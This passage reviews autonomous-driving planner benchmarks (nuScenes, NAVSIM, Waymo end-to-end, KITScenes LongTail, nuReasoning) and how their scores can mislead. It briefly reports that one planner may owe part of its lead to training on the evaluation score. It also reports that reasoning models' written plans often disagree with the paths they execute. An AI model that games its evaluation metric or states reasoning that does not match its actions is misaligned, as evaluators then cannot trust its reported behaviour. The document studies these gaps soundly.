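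The camera-based planners matched Ego-MLP's distance error only when they also received data on the car's own motion, and they then seem to have relied mostly on that data. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its detector found nothing, but its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. When they kept the real images but halved the speed input, the error rose to 3.19 m.

The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where holding speed and direction is nearly always right. The command also helps, because most teams derived it from where the human driver went next.

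The cameras were still of some use. Ego-MLP crossed the road edge nearly twice as often as UniAD, and blank images raised VAD's collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%.

Maps had a similar effect. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to predict the lane map as well as the path. Its average distance error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m, but road-edge crossings fell from 4.26 to 2.60%, and about a third of that drop came from pretraining. Collisions in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78%. Only 13% of the evaluation scenes contain turns, so the average scores made learning the map look harmful.

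Closed-loop tests confirm that a planner can't drive using only the car's own motion as input. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates real traffic in a simulator, AD-MLP, a planner of this kind, had a success rate of 1%. It also had the largest open-loop error of the five planners tested. An open-loop distance score can therefore identify a planner that ignores its surroundings if the scenes are varied enough.

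### NAVSIM: harder scenes and a simulated score

*NAVSIM* (2024) addresses the objection without new recordings. It filtered 120 hours of nuPlan's sensor data, removing moments in which a car that simply held its speed and direction scored more than 0.8 out of 1, because these were too easy. It also removed moments in which the human driver scored less than 0.8, because the labels were probably wrong. This left about 103,000 examples for training and 12,000 for testing. The score for holding speed and direction fell from 79% to about 21%, while the human score rose from 91% to 95%.

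A planner sees the sensor data once and commits to a path for the next 4 seconds. A program then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car has no at-fault collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the road. EP is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 1 if the car is never about to hit anything, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A safe, smooth plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92, even if the human driver took a different path. If the car leaves the road, the score is 0.

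On the selected scenes, a network given only the car's own motion and the direction command scored 65.6%. Four planners with cameras or lidar scored between 83.4 and 84.0%, and human drivers scored 94.8%. The constant-speed planner's low score is not evidence by itself that seeing the road matters, because the team chose the scenes on which that planner failed. But the team didn't use the own-motion network to choose scenes, so the 18-point gap between it and the four planners is good evidence that seeing the road improves scores on the test.

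The results also changed which planners seemed worth the computation needed to train them. Training PARA-Drive took three days on 80 graphics processors, and training TransFuser took one day on a single processor, but both scored 84.0%.

To check the score itself, the team ran 151 planners in nuPlan's simulator. For every type of planner, the new score agreed better with closed-loop results than nuPlan's distance-based score did. However, other drivers in NAVSIM don't react to the car, and a planner's knowledge of traffic behind it hardly affects the score because most rear-end collisions don't count. NAVSIM also lacks night driving and heavy rain because its scenes come from nuPlan.

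The second version adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping to the score. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) combines it with the simulator HUGSIM. HUGSIM builds 3D scenes from camera recordings and renders new images as the car moves, so it can test camera-based planners in closed loop, with surrounding vehicles that react.

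### Nvidia's recordings and the question of their labels

nuPlan's sensor recordings cover only 128 hours, because the complete set exceeds 200 TB. Nvidia's Physical AI dataset has more than 13 times as much. Alam and colleagues list 306,152 clips of 20 seconds, or 1,727 hours in total, from 25 countries, including the United States and many in Europe, and more than 2,500 cities. The cars have seven cameras, a lidar and nine radars. The cameras are not synchronised with one another or with the lidar, which makes the recordings less suitable for tests that need exact positions.

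Sources disagree about which of Nvidia's labels are public. In July 2026, Schwarzkopf and colleagues described the labels as promised but not yet available, and they also write in their KITScenes Multimodal paper that the recordings lack public annotations. But *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists object labels for the dataset and, as of October 2026, written explanations of driving decisions at 2,077 moments.

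Nvidia may have released object labels between July and October, but the October date applies only to the explanations, so the status of the object labels remains uncertain. The explanations are public but cover less than 1% of the clips. Neither group lists a public lane map.

The missing labels matter less for imitation learning than for testing. NAVSIM's score, for instance, requires boxes around other road users and a map of the drivable area, so nobody could compute it for these recordings without adding both.

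### Three test sets for rare events

Three datasets released in 2025 and 2026 concentrate on situations that ordinary recordings seldom contain, such as roadworks, accidents and objects on the road.

| | Waymo end-to-end | KITScenes LongTail | nuReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Scenes | 4,021 of 20 s | 1,000 of 9 s | 20,000 of 20 s |
| Total | 22 hours | 2.5 hours | 111 hours |
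| Training scenes | 2,037 | 500 | 17,000 |
| Validation scenes | 479 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Test scenes | 1,505 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Places | US cities | South-west Germany | 4 US cities |

Some of the published totals are inconsistent. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report about 12 hours for Waymo's set, but 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds add up to 22.3 hours, and other descriptions give a round figure of 5,000 scenes. Huang and colleagues report 105 hours for nuReasoning, which matches the 19,000 scenes with public labels.

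### Waymo: paths rated by people

Waymo's engineers used rules, automatic labels and Google's Gemini model to search their recordings for situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle, a vehicle cutting in or debris that could damage the car. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search kept 0.1%. People then checked the results and kept about 30% of them, or 0.03% of the total. This figure measures how strict the selection is, and individual kinds of event may be much rarer.

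For each scene, annotators picked the moment that required a driving decision. A prediction model generated up to 64 possible paths for the next 5 seconds, and the annotators chose three and rated them from 0 to 10. They deducted 2 points for each problem with safety, the law or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. This approach works even where a simulated score would fail, such as when the obstacle is a flock of birds, which has no clear bounding box for checking collisions, or when a driver has good reason to leave the road.

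A planned path receives the full rating of a human-rated path if it stays close enough to it. Outside that limit, its score is

s × 0.1^(r − 1)

where s is the rating and r is the deviation divided by the limit, taking the worse of the two directions. At 40 km/h or more, the limits along the road are 4 m after 3 seconds and 7.2 m after 5. Suppose a plan follows a path rated 10 but is 3 m behind after 3 seconds and 9 m behind after 5. It scores 10 for the first and 5.6 for the second, an average of 7.8. If several rated paths are nearby, the best result counts.

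However, no plan can score less than 4. A plan that turns right when every rated path turns left scores 4, and so does one that exactly follows a path rated 2 for being dangerous. The score therefore can't distinguish bad plans from terrible ones, which is a serious weakness in a test of rare and dangerous situations.

In the first public results, six planners with published reports scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Poutine, a language model adapted for driving, scored highest. Its developers used the rating score as the reward in training, so some of its lead may come from optimizing for that score. AutoVLA, a similar model whose developers rewarded a small distance error, scored 7.56. Distance error and human ratings often ranked entries differently. WayNet, for example, had one of the smallest distance errors on the leaderboard but a much lower rating score than most other entries.

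### KITScenes LongTail: stated and executed actions

For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded unusual driving in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest over two years. They chose road closures, accidents, roadworks and bad weather directly, and judged what else was rare by comparison with nuScenes. By that standard, overtaking at more than 100 km/h and night driving both counted as rare, although an ordinary night drive would not pass Waymo's filter.

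Each scene has an instruction, such as to overtake a lorry, and three reference paths. A planner receives 4 seconds of driving and plans the next 5. It scores 10 points for following the expert's path, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for crashing. Jerky or winding paths lose up to 2 points. If a plan only partly resembles a reference path, the score shrinks in proportion, so a similarity of 0.75 to the wrong-speed path gives 5.25. A plan that resembles none of the reference paths scores 3.5.

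To check the score, the team compared it with closed-loop results in a different simulator. The correlation was 0.59, compared with −0.45 for distance error, which should correlate negatively because a lower error is better. The new score correlates more strongly with closed-loop results, but it accounts for only about a third of their variation.

Several of the tested planners are reasoning models, which produce a written plan before producing a path. Wagner and colleagues compared the steering and acceleration in the written plan with those in the path. The last column shows how often they all matched.

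| Planner | Writes out its reasoning | Mean score | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 4.05 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Yes | 4.18 | 33% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 14% |

The best mean score was about half the maximum. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored higher than UniAD although they received only the current image from the front camera.

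Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cope better with rare events. But one reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored lower than UniAD and DMAD. It is doubtful that the written reasoning caused the advantage. When the team removed it from the four driving models, three improved slightly and OneVL lost 0.06 points. The comparison also doesn't control for differences in model size and training data.

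In another test, the team ignored the models' own paths and used a simple model of a car to convert the actions in their written reasoning into paths. This raised the scores of eight of the ten models but lowered those of the two Alpamayo models, which were the best planners. The team concludes that when a model's reasoning and path disagree, the reasoning is usually right. But some of the improvement may come from tuning, because the team had tuned the car model on 500 training scenes from the same dataset, while the planners had no training on it.

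### nuReasoning: explanations as training labels

Motional (2026) announced nuReasoning on 8 September 2026. Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, built the dataset from recordings in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Gemini rated clips for difficulty from 1 to 10, and people checked those rated 5 or higher and confirmed 82% of them. A clip with an unusual object qualified only if the object made the driver brake, yield, stop or change lanes.

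The scenes include camera and lidar recordings, bounding boxes, traffic lights and a lane map. Gemini models also wrote explanations of where things are, why the driver acted and what would have happened otherwise, which human reviewers then corrected. Before correction, the reviewers agreed with 85% of the explanations of decisions and 76% of the judgements about alternatives.

The planning score, which runs from 0 to 100, multiplies collision and road-keeping scores by a weighted average of progress (30%), comfort (20%) and similarity to the human driver's path (50%). Huang and colleagues trained their planner, nuVLA, with and without the explanations. It scored 73.1 with them and 65.0 without them. UniAD scored 55.7 and AutoVLA scored 59.1.

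nuVLA did not write any text while driving in this test. A version that did scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for an equivalent silent one, and took 8.5 times as long. This fits the results from KITScenes LongTail. Explanations may be useful as training labels even if writing them out on the road adds nothing.

Similarity to one recorded path makes up half the score, which brings back part of the problem that NAVSIM was meant to avoid. Alpamayo 1.5, which was not trained on nuReasoning, scored only 50.5. It avoided collisions about as well as UniAD and stayed on the road nearly as often, but its similarity score was 34, compared with UniAD's 49. The lower similarity could reflect bad driving or acceptable driving that differed from the recorded path.

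### A shortage of data or a shortage of good tests?

In their guide to dataset design, Schwarzkopf and colleagues distinguish two reasons research stalls. In a "data problem", nobody can train a good model because suitable recordings don't exist. In an "evaluation problem", people can train models but can't tell reliably which is better. They recommend diagnosing the problem first and recording new data only if nothing cheaper would solve it. Scale and variety help with a data problem, while an evaluation problem requires carefully selected data and a good metric.

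NAVSIM is the best example of this advice. Its team recorded no new driving. A new selection of existing recordings and a new score were enough to separate planners that use observations of the road from one that doesn't. More driving of the same kind would not have helped, because most of it would again have been straight. At the other extreme, Nvidia's recordings provide a great deal of training material but no obvious way to score a planner on it.

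Waymo's end-to-end dataset is also useful mainly for testing. Fine-tuning Waymo's baseline on the training scenes raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22, although the score's narrow range makes any gain look small.

The distinction fits nuPlan less well. Schwarzkopf and colleagues class it as a source of training data, but tests in its simulator showed that the model best at imitation was not the best at driving. nuReasoning is also used for both training and testing. nuVLA scored 52.6 on it after training on NAVSIM and 65.0 after training on nuReasoning's own scenes, which suggests a shortage of training data for rare events, though differences in sensors could explain part of the gap. Adding nuReasoning's explanations for the same scenes raised the score by another 8 points, so the shortage was partly of labels rather than hours of driving.

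The new tests are not yet conclusive either. Alpamayo 1.5 clearly beat AutoVLA and UniAD on KITScenes LongTail but came below both on nuReasoning. The results don't contradict each other, because the other two had trained on nuReasoning and the scores measure different things. But a developer choosing among the three planners would rank Alpamayo 1.5 first on one test and last on the other. All three test sets are also open-loop, so none tests whether a planner can recover from its own mistake.

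### Downloads and licences

nuPlan's published sensor data takes up more than 20 TB, which would take over 18 days to download at 100 megabits per second. Keeping only two frames per second reduces it to 2 TB, and NAVSIM's selected scenes take up 450 GB, or about 10 hours of downloading. The NAVSIM team held a competition in 2024 that drew 143 teams, and the manageable size probably contributed to that.

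Free access often comes with conditions. In March 2026, Alam and colleagues checked 26 driving datasets and confirmed that 23 were publicly accessible, though some required registration or acceptance of a licence. Of the other three, one was private, one required a university affiliation and one had to be requested by email. Nvidia's recordings are available only under the company's own licence.

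Licences for driving datasets often rule out commercial use, according to idw's *Einfach bessere Daten* (2026), a press release from the FZI Research Center for Information Technology. This restriction affects start-ups more than companies with their own fleets. On 22 September 2026, the FZI released FZI-AURA, a set of synchronised camera, lidar and radar recordings that companies may use commercially. The FZI is adding labels in stages, including 3D boxes, tracks and a class for each lidar point.
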